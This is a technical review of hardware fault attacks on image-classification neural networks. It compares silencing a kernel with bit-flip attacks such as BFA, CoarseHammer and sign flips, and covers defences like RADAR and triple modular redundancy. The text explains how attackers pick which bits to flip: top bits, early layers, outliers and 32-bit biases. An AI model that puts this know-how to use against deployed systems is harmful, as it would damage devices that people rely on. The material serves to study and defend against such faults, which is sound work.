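The kernel rankings in HarDNN held up on new pictures of the same kind, which Mahmoud and colleagues had set aside. Pictures of a different kind can change the order considerably. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked Inception-v3's kernels by how much each one contributes to the success of adversarial pictures, which are altered slightly to force a wrong label. This ranking's correlation with the one for normal accuracy was only 0.3. That is an extreme case because the two rankings measure different things, but a device that sees mostly bedrooms should still have its kernels ranked on pictures of bedrooms.

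A list of the most important kernels in one network does not apply to a separately trained copy, because the copy's kernels come in a different order. But the link between a kernel's properties and the damage caused by removing it can carry over. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starts. They used three of them to fit a model that predicts, from properties such as selectivity, which class would lose the most accuracy if a kernel were removed. On the other two copies, the predictions were correct for 38% to 39% of the kernels, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

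Rankings also lose their value when the network is retrained after pruning. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compares the scores of pruned parameters with the final accuracy after retraining and finds no significant correlation (−0.006 for weight size and 0.046 for a Taylor score). This result does not count against using the scores for faults, because a network on a faulty device is not retrained.

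The evidence is mixed on whether the same channels are vulnerable to different kinds of fault. Mahmoud and colleagues compared random wrong values with single bit flips and report that each channel's share of the total vulnerability hardly changed. The differences they list are less than 0.0001, but the shares are also small. If the figures are differences per channel, they amount to 3% of an average channel's share in AlexNet and 31% in SqueezeNet. Both kinds of fault also change only one value, so the agreement is little evidence about faults that affect whole channels.

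For a channel stuck at v, the Taylor estimate becomes

ΔL ≈ Σ (v − a) · ∂L/∂a

Suppose channel A holds 4 with a gradient of −0.1, and channel B holds 0 with a gradient of 0.3, each at a single position. Silencing A raises the estimated loss by 0.4, and silencing B doesn't change it. If a fault instead fixes either channel at 6, the estimated loss falls by 0.2 for A and rises by 1.8 for B, which reverses their ranking. A designer who protected only the kernels whose silencing raises the loss would leave B unprotected, so each kind of fault that the hardware can produce needs its own ranking.

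## How does a bit-flip attack choose the weights it damages?

A bit-flip attack changes a few bits of the network parameters stored in a device's memory. The attacker searches for the bits that raise the network's loss the most when flipped. This is the ranking problem from the previous section, with single bits instead of kernels. In an 8-bit network, the search nearly always picks the most significant bit of a weight, often in an early convolutional layer, and a dozen or so flips can reduce the network's accuracy to that of random guessing. A 2026 study found that the biases, which most earlier attacks ignored, are even easier targets.

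Attackers can flip bits with Rowhammer, a technique of accessing rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. Unless stated otherwise, researchers in the studies below flipped the bits in software.

### The top bit of an 8-bit weight

Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement. The eight bits of a weight, b₇ to b₀, stand for the integer

−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

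The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The number −2 is 11111110, and flipping its top bit gives 01111110, or 126. Flipping the top bit moves any weight by 128 steps, half of the 256 available codes, while flipping the lowest bit moves it by one.

In the example kernel of the first section, changing the weight −2 to 126 raises the output on a patch of ones from 5 to 133. The output then depends almost entirely on the pixel under the damaged weight. Because the kernel uses the same weight at every position, a single flip can distort the whole output channel.

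### Floating-point weights need no search

Networks that have not been quantised usually store each weight in 32 bits, with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and 23 fraction bits m:

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2²³)

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its top bit changes e to 254 and the weight to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

In an early study of such faults, *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues estimated that 40% to 50% of a model's parameters each had at least one bit whose flip could lower accuracy by more than 10%. The damaging flips made a parameter drastically larger. ReLU can limit the damage when a flip makes a weight hugely negative, because it sets negative values to zero. Flips in the stored means and variances of batch normalisation did negligible damage. This makes sense for the variance, since dividing by a huge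 number leaves the channel at its shift β, which is an ordinary value.

An attacker hardly needs to choose which weight to damage in a network with floating-point weights. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped the top exponent bit of one random weight in ResNet-18, and the network stopped working. If the weights are quantised to 8 bits, flipping any bit of a weight still leaves it within its layer's range. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, note that Hong and colleagues found no such fragile parameters in VGG-16 after quantising it to 8 bits.

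### How BFA searches

Rakin and colleagues designed their bit-flip attack, BFA, for quantised networks. It requires all of the network's weights and a small sample of images, by default 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. It doesn't require the correct labels, because it uses the undamaged network's predictions instead.

BFA ranks bits by the gradient of the loss, as the Taylor score in the previous section ranks kernels. Suppose a weight is stored as 5 and the loss rises by 0.01 for each step the weight moves down. Setting the top bit to 1 moves the weight down 128 steps, so the estimated rise is 1.28. Setting the next bit to 1 moves it up 64 steps, so the loss should fall by 0.64, and BFA would not flip that bit. Within a weight, each bit has twice the gradient of the bit below it, which is why such searches almost always choose top bits.

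The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every bit, and find the bit with the largest one in each layer.
2. Flip the chosen bit of one layer, measure the loss on the sample, and restore the bit. Repeat this for every layer.
3. Make the flip that raised the loss the most permanent.
4. Start again with the damaged network.

The second step matters because a gradient poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as 128 quantization steps. BFA corrects the estimate by measuring the loss, but only for one candidate flip per layer. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers, so each round tests only about 20 of the 93.5 million possible bit flips.

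### Thirteen flips

ResNet-18, with its weights quantised to 8 bits, labelled 69.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The bit-flip attack (BFA) reduced it to chance accuracy (0.1%) with 13 flips, the median of five runs. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 flips each, and AlexNet took 17.

As a control, Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Each 8-bit weight has one top bit, so about 12 of those flips should have hit a top bit. BFA flipped about the same number of top bits and destroyed the network's accuracy. Flipping top bits therefore does little damage unless the attack chooses the right weights.

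In four residual networks for CIFAR-10, the number of flips the attack needed showed no clear relation to whether the weights were stored with 4, 6 or 8 bits. This fits the arithmetic, because at each of these widths, flipping the top bit shifts a weight by half the number of values it can take.

### Where the chosen bits are

In VGG-16, nine of the 15 flips that reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10% were in the first six layers. Rakin and colleagues then restricted the search to one layer at a time. Twenty flips in the first convolutional layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, whereas 20 in the last layer reduced it to 84.61%.

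*DeepHammer* (2020), which presents a version of the attack for real memory, reports the same pattern in VGG networks and AlexNet. In residual networks, most of the bits the attack chose were at the front and end of the network.

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed breakdown in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained VGG-11 and the small residual network ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 five times each, then ran the bit-flip attack (BFA) five times on each trained copy.

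| Network | Layers | Share of flips | Share of accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | First convolutional | 22% | 51% |
| | Second convolutional | 15% | 26% |
| | Third to fifth convolutional | 41% | 21% |
| | Sixth to eighth convolutional | 8% | 1% |
| | Fully connected | 13% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | First convolutional | 21% | 24% |
| | Next six convolutional | 28% | 49% |
| | Middle six convolutional | 24% | 21% |
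| | Last six convolutional | 22% | 6% |
| | Fully connected | 5% | 1% |

The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 of the network's roughly 270,000 weights, or 0.16%, but BFA put 21% of its flips there. Hector and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating as they pass through later layers. Weight sharing probably contributes too. A first-layer weight in this network is applied at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions and a weight in the last convolutional layers at 8 × 8 = 64, so an error in a first-layer weight enters the computation at many more places.

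Each layer's share of the accuracy loss depends partly on the order of the flips. A flip made while the network is at 90% accuracy can remove 30 points, but one made at 12% can remove only about two. If BFA tends to start with early layers, their shares are raised by being attacked first as well as by their sensitivity.

*SANAI* (2026) avoids this problem by testing each layer separately, with random flips at the same small rate. In every network tested, a few early or narrow layers were fragile and the large late layers were robust. At equal rates, a layer with 100 times as many weights receives 100 times as many flips, so the late layers withstood far more flips. The last layer can be an exception. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports that the first convolutional layer and the last layer, which computes the final scores, were particularly vulnerable to an attack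 on overall accuracy.

### The count depends on the training run

Hector and colleagues also counted the bit flips needed to lower accuracy to each of four levels. They used five copies of each network, trained the same way from different random starts. The table gives the average count for the most fragile copy and the most robust one.

| Accuracy after the attack | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
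| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 flips | 3.0 to 4.0 flips |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

A different random start can change the number of flips almost fourfold. All five copies used the same training recipe, so this comparison isolates the effect of the random start, which the tests of stuck channels on accelerators could not do. The choice of attack images also matters. For the most robust VGG-11, the number of flips needed to reach 11% had a standard deviation of 52 across five sets of images.

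Most of the flips, and most of this variation, come after the network has become useless. The accuracy of the most robust VGG-11 fell to 25% after about 20 flips and took over 90 more to reach 11%. Hector and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several levels of accuracy or limiting the number of flips.

An attack on one published VGG-11 needs only 10 flips. In each of the network's layers, all the weights are close to zero except one, whose size is close to 3. In this form of quantisation, one step equals the layer's largest weight divided by 127. Flipping the top bit of any weight changes it by 128 steps, which is slightly more than the largest weight. If a typical weight in such a layer is 0.1, flipping its top bit changes it by about 3, or 30 times its own size. A single outlier can therefore make every other weight in its layer a better target.

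### A case where BFA picks the wrong layer

BFA keeps the best single flip in each round, which may not lead to the best set of flips. Hector and colleagues show this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its one convolutional layer has 32 kernels of size 3×3, like the first layer of the clothing network on the microcontroller, and is followed by four fully connected layers.

BFA put almost all its flips in the last layer, where the gradients were largest. When Hector and colleagues allowed flips only in the convolutional layer, the attack lowered the network's accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. The initial gradients did not indicate this, because they rose in the convolutional layer only after BFA had made ten flips in the last layer.

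The restriction has the opposite effect on the same network without its convolutional layer. The attack became much weaker when it could flip bits only in the first fully connected layer, needing about 40 more flips to reduce accuracy to 50%. The network's weakness was therefore specific to the kernels. Counting BFA's flips in each layer can fail to reveal this weakness, and a network that seems robust to BFA may have a fragile first layer.

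### Flipping one sign per kernel

The attack in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) selects the largest weights in a network's first ten layers, with at most one per kernel, and flips their signs. It uses no images or gradients.

The main experiments are on 32-bit floating-point networks, where flipping the sign bit turns a weight w into −w. This changes the weight by twice its size, so only large weights are worth flipping. In 8-bit two's complement, by contrast, flipping the top bit moves every weight by 128 steps, even a weight of zero.

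The limit of one flip per kernel prevents two changes from cancelling each other. Changing the example kernel's largest weight from 5 to −5 lowers its output on a patch of ones from 5 to −5. Also changing the −3 to 3 raises the output to 1. Many early kernels detect edges and have large weights of both signs, so such cancellation is likely.

MobileNetV3-Large has an accuracy of 74.0% on ImageNet. Two sign flips lowered its accuracy to about 14%. A third flip in a kernel that already had one raised accuracy to 39%, whereas a third flip in a different kernel lowered it to 4%.

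The choice of layers made an even larger difference in ShuffleNetV2, a compact network with 69.4% accuracy. Galil and colleagues report losses as a share of the original accuracy, but the table gives them in percentage points.

| Layers searched | 1 flip | 2 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First 10 | 65.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| First only | 41.3 | 37.2 | 61.4 |
| Last 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

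ShuffleNetV2's largest weights are in late layers, where flipping their signs barely changes accuracy. If the attack searches only the first ten layers, it finds a weight whose sign flip alone lowers accuracy by 65 points.

ShuffleNetV2 is an extreme case. In ResNet-50, one flip chosen by the same rule lowered accuracy from 80.4% by only about five percentage points. A second version of the attack also uses gradients from one pass over random noise to choose the weight. With this version, one flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to about 0.5%. ResNet-50 therefore also has a weight whose sign is critical to its accuracy, but size alone isn't enough to identify it.

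Random sign flips were much less harmful. In many of the 48 ImageNet networks, even 100,000 flips did not consistently lower accuracy, though 16 networks lost at least half of their accuracy with that many.

Some of the paper's other results are less certain. Galil and colleagues write that sign flips usually harm image networks more than exponent flips do, but after ten flips this was true of only six of the eleven networks they list. For ten sign flips chosen without gradients in ResNet-50, the relative accuracy loss is 51.9% in one table and 99.7% in another. They also label the same figures as 32-bit results in one table and 8-bit results in another, so the size of the effect in 8-bit networks is unclear.

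*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024), by Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, presents B3FA, an attack that applies a similar rule to 8-bit networks and needs only part of the weight bits. According to Abumandour and colleagues, B3FA picks the kernels with the largest weight norm per element and flips the top bits of their largest weights. In two's complement, flipping a given bit changes a weight by the same amount whether the weight is large or small. The rule can therefore work only if kernels with large weights are important, and the previous section showed that large weights are an unreliable sign of importance.

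### Biases are easier targets than weights

Quantised networks do not store everything in 8 bits. They keep each kernel's bias in 32 bits, like the sums to which the device adds it. Flipping bit k of a bias changes it by

s · 2^k

where s is the real value of one step. Suppose s is 0.0005 and the channel's values run from 0 to 6. Flipping any of the upper 16 bits then moves the bias by at least 33, over five times the whole range. The device adds the bias at every position, so every value in the channel ends up at one of its limits, for every picture.

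The sign of the bias usually determines whether a bit flip pushes the channel to its upper or lower limit. A small positive bias has zeros in its upper bits, so flipping one normally adds a large number and saturates the channel. A small negative bias has ones there, so flipping one normally subtracts a large number and drives the channel to its lowest value, which is zero after ReLU. Flipping the top bit has the opposite effect in both cases.

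Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in a ResNet-18 with 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The median loss in accuracy was 75 percentage points for flips in high-precision parameters and 0 points for flips in 8-bit weights. The worst stuck channel in the FINN networks for CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 34 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the highest value in the FINN networks was 1, which healthy channels also output, whereas an 8-bit channel can saturate far above its usual values.

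In the six convolutional networks studied, 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits, so a random flip seldom hits one of the biases, which are stored as 32-bit parameters. After 64 random flips anywhere in the parameters, median accuracy was almost unchanged in five of the six networks. The exception was DS-CNN, a small network for spoken commands, where 32-bit parameters hold 9.7% of the bits and random flips reduced accuracy to chance in a third of the runs. The protection against random flips comes from how few bits the biases occupy, although earlier work credited quantisation.

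The CoarseHammer attack flips random bits in the networks' 32-bit parameters, without using the weights, gradients or images. Within 32 flips, it reduced each of the six networks tested to chance accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs. Quantising the weights more coarsely made little difference, because the biases stay at 32 bits.

For comparison, BFA was rerun on the same networks, on the assumption that every bit it chose would flip. It reduced four networks, including ResNet-18, to chance accuracy within 6 to 19 flips. CoarseHammer's successful runs needed a median of two to four flips, although it did not search for the best bits.

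BFA also essentially destroyed the other two networks, though it stopped slightly before their test accuracy fell to chance. It ends its search when accuracy on its own sample of images reaches chance, which Abumandour and colleagues define as the accuracy of always naming the most common class. That is 11.2% for ResNet-50's ten classes and 50% for MobileNetV1's two. When the search ended, ResNet-50 still scored 13.0% on the test pictures and MobileNetV1 50.3%. On 1,000 test pictures, those scores are 18 and three correct answers above chance.

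CoarseHammer also worked on a desktop computer with real memory faults, where an average of three to twelve flips hit the intended parameters. The median accuracy of ResNet-18 fell to 9.3%. ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%, and MobileNetV1 from 85.4% to 52.8%.

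## Is silencing a kernel as harmful as flipping bits in important weights?

Silencing a kernel is probably less harmful, although no published study appears to have measured both on the same network. Silencing removes only what the kernel contributed, whereas flipping a bit can add a false signal many times larger. Gaine and colleagues, however, liken the accuracy loss of up to 20% from omitting one kernel to the damage from a few flips by the Bit-Flip Attack (BFA). They write that these flips "usually result in turning off an initially important kernel".

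They did no bit-flip experiment of their own and cite Rakin and colleagues, who designed BFA, as their evidence. Rakin and colleagues do not mention kernels turning off. They attribute the damage to noise that grows as it passes through later layers, and they warn that this explanation may be too simple for some networks.

### Two flips in the example kernel

The example kernel has the rows (2, −1, 0), (3, 5, −2) and (0, 1, −3) and outputs 5 on a patch of ones. Silencing the kernel changes the output to 0. Flipping the top bit of the central weight changes both that weight and the output from 5 to −123, and ReLU then turns the output into 0. On this patch, the flip does exactly what Gaine and colleagues describe. Flipping the top bit of the −2 instead changes that weight to 126 and raises the output to 133.

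The table shows the output after ReLU on four patches whose pixels are 1 (bright) or 0 (dark).

| Bright pixels | Healthy | Silenced | 5 becomes −123 | −2 becomes 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 5 | 0 | 0 | 133 |
| Left and middle columns | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Left column only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Right column only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 123 |

The flip in the central weight silences the kernel only where the central pixel is bright. The flip in the −2 weight preserves some of the correct responses but adds a huge response wherever the pixel to the right of the centre is bright. The healthy kernel outputs at most 11 on such patches, so 133 is about 12 times its maximum.

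Silencing a kernel changes nothing wherever its output was already zero. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes the kernel's sum by

±128 · S · x_c(i + m, j + n)

where S is the real value of one weight step and x_c(i + m, j + n) is the input that the weight multiplies. The size of this change does not depend on how much the weight, or the kernel, contributed before the fault.

### Which flips silence a kernel

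Whether a flip raises or lowers the sum depends on the weight and its input. The top bit of a zero or positive weight is 0, and flipping it subtracts 128 steps from the weight. Flipping the top bit of a negative weight adds 128 steps. Inputs that come from ReLU are never negative, so in the deeper layers of most networks, a flip that reduces a weight can only lower the kernel's sum, and one that increases a weight can only raise it. In the first layer, dark pixels become negative if the program subtracts the average brightness from each picture, so a flip that lowers the sum on bright patches raises it on dark ones.

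Batch normalisation reverses the direction of a change in the convolution's output when γ is negative. With √(σ² + ε) = 2 and γ = 1.5, a change of −128 becomes −96 after normalisation. With γ = −1.5 it becomes +96, so a flip that would otherwise have silenced the kernel increases its channel's output instead. If normalisation is folded into the convolution, no later step reverses the change, because the stored weights already include the sign of γ.

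Clipping limits the damage from an inflated channel. Suppose the device clips the example channel at 11. On the patch of ones, the bit flip in the −2 weight then gives 11 instead of 133. This is an error of 6, only slightly more than the error of 5 from silencing. But on the patch with only the right column bright, the flip causes an error of 11 and silencing causes none. After ReLU, many channels are zero most of the time, so their normal values are usually much closer to zero than to the upper limit. For a channel with a mean of 2, fixing it at 0 adds 2² = 4 to the mean squared error, while fixing it at 11 adds 9² = 81.

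### BFA mostly pushes values up

If BFA worked mainly by turning kernels off, we would expect it to choose mostly weights that are zero or positive. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) recorded which weights it chose in 100 simulated attacks of ten flips each on two 8-bit residual networks.

| Bit flipped | ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit, 1 to 0 (negative weight becomes large and positive) | 897 | 666 |
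| Top bit, 0 to 1 (weight becomes large and negative) | 16 | 334 |
| Any other bit | 87 | 0 |

In ResNet-18, 98% of the top-bit flips (897 of 913) turned a negative weight into a large positive one. In ResNet-20, two thirds did. If about half the weights are negative and BFA selected weights regardless of sign, the share would be about half in both networks.

These counts cover all layers, including the first, whose inputs may be negative, and the final fully connected layer, which has no kernels. They also don't include what happened to the output channels. For both reasons, they can't establish how many flips inflated a channel. But the ResNet-18 counts are hard to reconcile with the view that the flips usually turn kernels off.

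Most of the chosen weights were small. On a scale from −128 to 127, 936 of the flips in ResNet-18 and 844 of those in ResNet-20 hit weights between −32 and 32. *ZeBRA* (2021), which presents a bit-flip attack that needs no real data, reports the same tendency to make small weights large. A weight that BFA flips may therefore have mattered little before the attack. Setting a weight in this range to zero would change it by at most 32, whereas the flip changes it by 128.

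### Removing the damaged weights restores most of the accuracy

*RADAR* is a defence that divides the weights into groups, checks each group for damage, and sets every weight in a damaged group to zero. This removes the false signal along with everything useful that the group contributed. If BFA did its damage by removing an important contribution, zeroing the group should not help.

It helped a great deal in simulation. The range in the last column covers different ways of forming the groups, which had 128 to 512 weights in ResNet-18 and 8 to 32 in ResNet-20.

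| Network | No fault | After ten flips | After zeroing the damaged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 57.46% to 66.33% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% to 81.07% |

*RADAR* claims in its abstract that ResNet-18's accuracy recovers to above 69%, but its results table lists no accuracy that high after an attack.

Some of these groups are close in size to whole kernels. A first-layer kernel in ResNet-18 has 147 weights, and a kernel that receives 64 channels has 576. If each kernel's weights are stored together in memory, as they usually are, a group of 512 consecutive weights covers most of an early kernel or several of them. Zeroing such groups left the network at 57.46% accuracy, a loss of about 12 percentage points, while leaving the flips in place lowered accuracy by almost 70 points. The comparison is rough because deeper kernels have up to 4,608 weights,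 so a group covers only a small part of one. The check also missed some flips, which may account for part of the remaining loss.

ResNet-20, the smaller network, lost more accuracy. A group of 32 weights is larger than one of its first-layer kernels, which has 27. With consecutive groups of 32, accuracy recovered only to 61.62%, which is 28.5 points below the fault-free network. Losing the weights around BFA's targets can therefore also reduce accuracy substantially, although the flips themselves lowered it by 72 points.

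Gaine and colleagues' own experiment with wrong biases fits this explanation. When they added a check in simulation that reset values beyond a fixed bound, accuracy returned to its fault-free level. Evidently the large false value had caused the damage, and the network could do without the correct bias.

### Where the claim fits better

Some faults can change a bit in only one direction. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (2023), Dumont, Hector and colleagues adapted BFA to a laser that can only change bits from 0 to 1. Such a fault in the top bit of a weight can only lower the weight. When the kernel's inputs come from ReLU, the fault can only lower the kernel's sum, so several such faults in one kernel could turn it off on most patches. Gaine and colleagues' explanation fits this kind of fault much better than BFA.

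Dumont and colleagues tested their attack on a real microcontroller, using the same software library as Gaine and colleagues. In a tiny network that distinguishes three species of iris, setting five bits to 1 lowered accuracy from 96% to 30%, about the level of guessing. But their networks were fully connected, so the result doesn't show how such faults affect kernels.

"Turning off" a kernel could also mean, more loosely, that it no longer detects its feature. Galil and colleagues write that flipping one sign bit can completely disrupt a kernel's ability to extract features, and a saturated channel would also count as turned off in this sense. The two faults still aren't equally harmful, because the next layer receives different values. In the FINN network with two-bit weights, Gambardella and colleagues found that the worst channel stuck at +1 reduced accuracy by over five times as much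 as the worst one stuck at 0. The bias flips studied by Abumandour and colleagues, which can drive a whole channel to one of its limits, typically reduced accuracy far more than either.

A bit flip can also cause a skip. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) studies flips in a network's program code instead of its weights. In one case, a single flip made a comparison always true, so all the threads that should have shared the computation skipped it. Gaine and colleagues explain that a laser can cause a skip by changing the bits of an instruction. A flip in stored code would repeat the skip for every picture until someone restored the program.

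### Other differences between the two faults

The table compares skipping a kernel on a microcontroller with flipping bits in stored weights or biases.

| | Skipping one kernel | Flipping stored bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | One per picture | 11 to 17 for chance accuracy in four ImageNet networks attacked with BFA |
| Largest reported loss | "Up to 20%", simulated | Down to chance accuracy |
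| Persistence | One picture | Until someone restores the stored values |
| Knowledge of the model | How the program runs, plus a ranking to pick the worst kernel | All weights for BFA, only the architecture for CoarseHammer |
| Access | Physical access to the device | A program on the same computer for Rowhammer |
| Repeating and combining faults | Every picture needs a new fault, but one early exit omits many kernels | Flips add up, but not every bit can be flipped |
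| Visible in stored weights | No | Yes |

For a device in use, the harm depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. If skipping a kernel lowers accuracy by 20 points but the fault succeeds on only one picture in ten, average accuracy falls by two points. A flipped bit usually affects every later picture. However, a broken accelerator unit can silence the same kernel permanently, and the laser faults of Dumont and colleagues disturb a weight only while the program reads it. The stored value stays correct, so a memory check would find nothing.

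A check of the stored weights would not detect a skipped kernel. Gaine and colleagues suggest monitoring the program's running time, because skipping a kernel shortens it.

Bit-flip attacks differ in how much information the attacker needs. The attack in *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) still needs the network's weights, but it replaces the real images with synthetic ones that match the statistics stored in the network's batch normalisation. Four simulated flips lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.96% to 13.94%.

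BFA's low flip counts also depend on being able to flip every chosen bit. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory in which between 0.01 and 10 bits per million could flip. BFA did not reduce any of their six convolutional networks to chance accuracy, because few of its chosen bits could flip. Skipping a kernel can also fail in practice, as the failed pulses and crashes in Gaine and colleagues' experiments show, so neither method's simulated results show how often it would succeed on a device.

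### "Up to 20%" and "chance accuracy" are not comparable

The figure of up to 20% comes from a network with 80 kernels and ten classes, tested on sets of 100 images. It results from one fault, with at most 80 kernels to choose from. The best-known BFA result comes from ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with a thousand classes and 13 flips chosen from 93.5 million bits. Chance accuracy also differs, at 10% for the clothing network and 0.1% on ImageNet.

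Dividing the accuracy loss by the number of faults doesn't solve the problem, because the last few flips of an attack like BFA are made when the network is already almost useless and has little accuracy left to lose. BFA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 69.4 points with 13 flips, or 5.3 points per flip. Judged by that average, skipping one kernel would look about three to four times as harmful as flipping one bit.

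Counting the flips that cause the same loss as one skip is more informative. Hector and colleagues needed an average of 1.6 to 3.6 flips to lower ResNet-20's accuracy to 75% on CIFAR-10. Without faults, the 8-bit ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 92.28% in Rakin and colleagues' work and 90.15% in *RADAR*, so a fall to 75% is a loss of roughly 15 to 17 points. Skipping the most harmful kernel in the clothing network lowered accuracy by about 15 or 20 points, depending on how one reads "20%". Gaine and colleagues' comparison is therefore reasonable if it refers to the loss from the first few flips, although their explanation is weakly supported.

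For larger accuracy losses, bit flips seem more effective. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about 30 chosen kernels to reduce Inception-v3 to chance accuracy, compared with the 11 to 17 flips that BFA needed in its four ImageNet networks. This comparison is also imperfect, because Ghorbani and Zou replaced each channel with its mean instead of zero and used a fixed ranking, whereas BFA searches again after every flip. Another search might find fewer than 30 kernels that do the same damage.

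Both faults were mild in these large networks when the researchers chose the kernels or bits at random.

### How to compare them fairly

Researchers have mostly studied the two faults separately. Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022) note in *Mind the Scaling Factors* that most work on hardware faults in networks studies bit flips in memory rather than errors in the computation. The survey table by Hommes and colleagues lists no earlier physical experiment with both skipped instructions and changed data as outcomes. Their own experiment had both, but they used the faults to trigger a backdoor and did not compare the accuracy lost to each.

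The clothing network would suit a direct comparison because it is small enough to test every fault. Its convolutional layers have 80 kernels and 14,112 weights. Silencing each kernel and flipping the top bit of each weight, one at a time, would take about 142 million forward passes, since each fault must be tested on all 10,000 test pictures. This would give the exact average and worst-case loss of accuracy on those pictures for both kinds of fault.

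Such a test tends to make bit flips look more harmful, because the worst of 14,112 faults is likely to be more extreme than the worst of 80. It should therefore also compare, for each kernel, the loss from silencing it with the average and largest losses from flipping a bit in one of its weights. Biases need a separate test. The library that Gaine and colleagues used stores them in 8 bits, so a bit flip there cannot produce the enormous values that Abumandour and colleagues obtained with 32-bit biases.

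When testing several faults at once, both methods should use the same number of faults, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, all present during every picture. For each number, researchers would test the worst set they can find and many random sets. The average loss over the random sets estimates the effect of accidental faults. A simple search for the worst set silences the most harmful kernel, tests all the others again and repeats. Choosing ten kernels this way takes 755 test runs, and the search for bits should get the same amount of computation. The pictures used to choose the targets should be different from those used to measure the loss, because the largest loss found in a search is partly due to chance.

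Both faults should be tested on the same five or more trained copies of the network, because copies differ between random starts and training settings. Hector and colleagues found that the number of bit flips needed to lower VGG-11's accuracy to 20% changed by almost 20 when they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Anyone comparing the faults would also have to state what a skipped kernel leaves in memory, since old values could do more harm than zeros.

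The same experiment could test Gaine and colleagues' explanation directly. After each harmful flip, researchers would silence the kernel that contains the damaged weight and measure accuracy again. Suppose the healthy network scores 90%, the flip lowers it to 50%, and silencing the damaged kernel brings it back to 85%. The loss of the kernel would account for five of the 40 points, and the false values for the other 35. If accuracy stayed near 50%, the flip would have lowered accuracy by turning the kernel off.

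## What reduces the damage when a kernel fails?

A designer can duplicate the important kernels, train the network to tolerate faults, or have the device check its computations. In one network on an accelerator, a single stuck channel could lower accuracy by up to 34 percentage points, and training with simulated faults reduced that maximum to four. Researchers have done much less testing of protections against skipped kernels on microcontrollers, and a check designed for one kind of fault often misses another.

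### Three copies and a vote

The standard protection in safety-critical hardware is triple modular redundancy. Three copies of the hardware do the same computation, and a voter passes on the value that at least two of them output. If a broken copy outputs 1 and the other two output −1, the next layer receives −1 and the fault has no effect. The two extra copies add 200% overhead, and the voter adds a little more.

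Gambardella and colleagues propose selective channel replication, which triplicates only the critical channels. The designer sets a limit on accuracy loss, fixes each channel in turn at each of its possible values, and triplicates the channels that cause a loss at or above the limit. The table gives the overhead for the 1-bit network, which has 1,920 channels in the layers they tested.

| Limit on the loss | Channels to triplicate | Extra operations |
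|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 386 | 173.47% |
| 1 point | 221 | 129.70% |
| 2 points | 70 | 49.87% |

With a limit of one point, the designer triplicates only 12% of the channels, but the network needs 130% more operations. Many of the critical channels are in layer 1, which does 49% of the network's multiplications, according to a calculation from the layer sizes that reproduces the published overheads. Triplicating 51 of this layer's 64 channels accounts for 77 of the 130 percentage points.

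The more precise networks need an overhead of 105% to 109% even for a limit of two points. But if a designer needs a worst-case error rate below 21.8%, about one point above the fault-free error rate of the 1-bit network, a network with two-bit channel values needs less hardware than a 1-bit network with more of its channels triplicated.

Two copies are enough to detect an error, as in HarDNN, but voting requires three. *ESupNNet* (2026) describes other ways to save hardware, such as approximate copies, which use less hardware but mask fewer errors. *ProWAFT* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses an FPGA's ability to rewrite part of its circuitry while running. It triplicates selected regions of the chip according to the current workload, balancing the risk of errors against delay and energy.

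Setting a broken unit's output to zero takes fewer resources, and *Safe-NEureka* (2026) reports this method from earlier work on FPGA accelerators. In the FINN network with two-bit weights, zeroing a stuck channel would limit the accuracy loss from the worst single channel to 1.85 points instead of 10.11. The device must first detect which unit is broken, and the method does not work in a network whose channels can hold only −1 and 1.

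### Choosing which channels share a unit

A designer can choose which channels share a unit without adding hardware, because the order of the kernels makes no difference to a fault-free network. For example, in a layer with four channels, A to D, and two units, channel A could share a unit with B, C or D.

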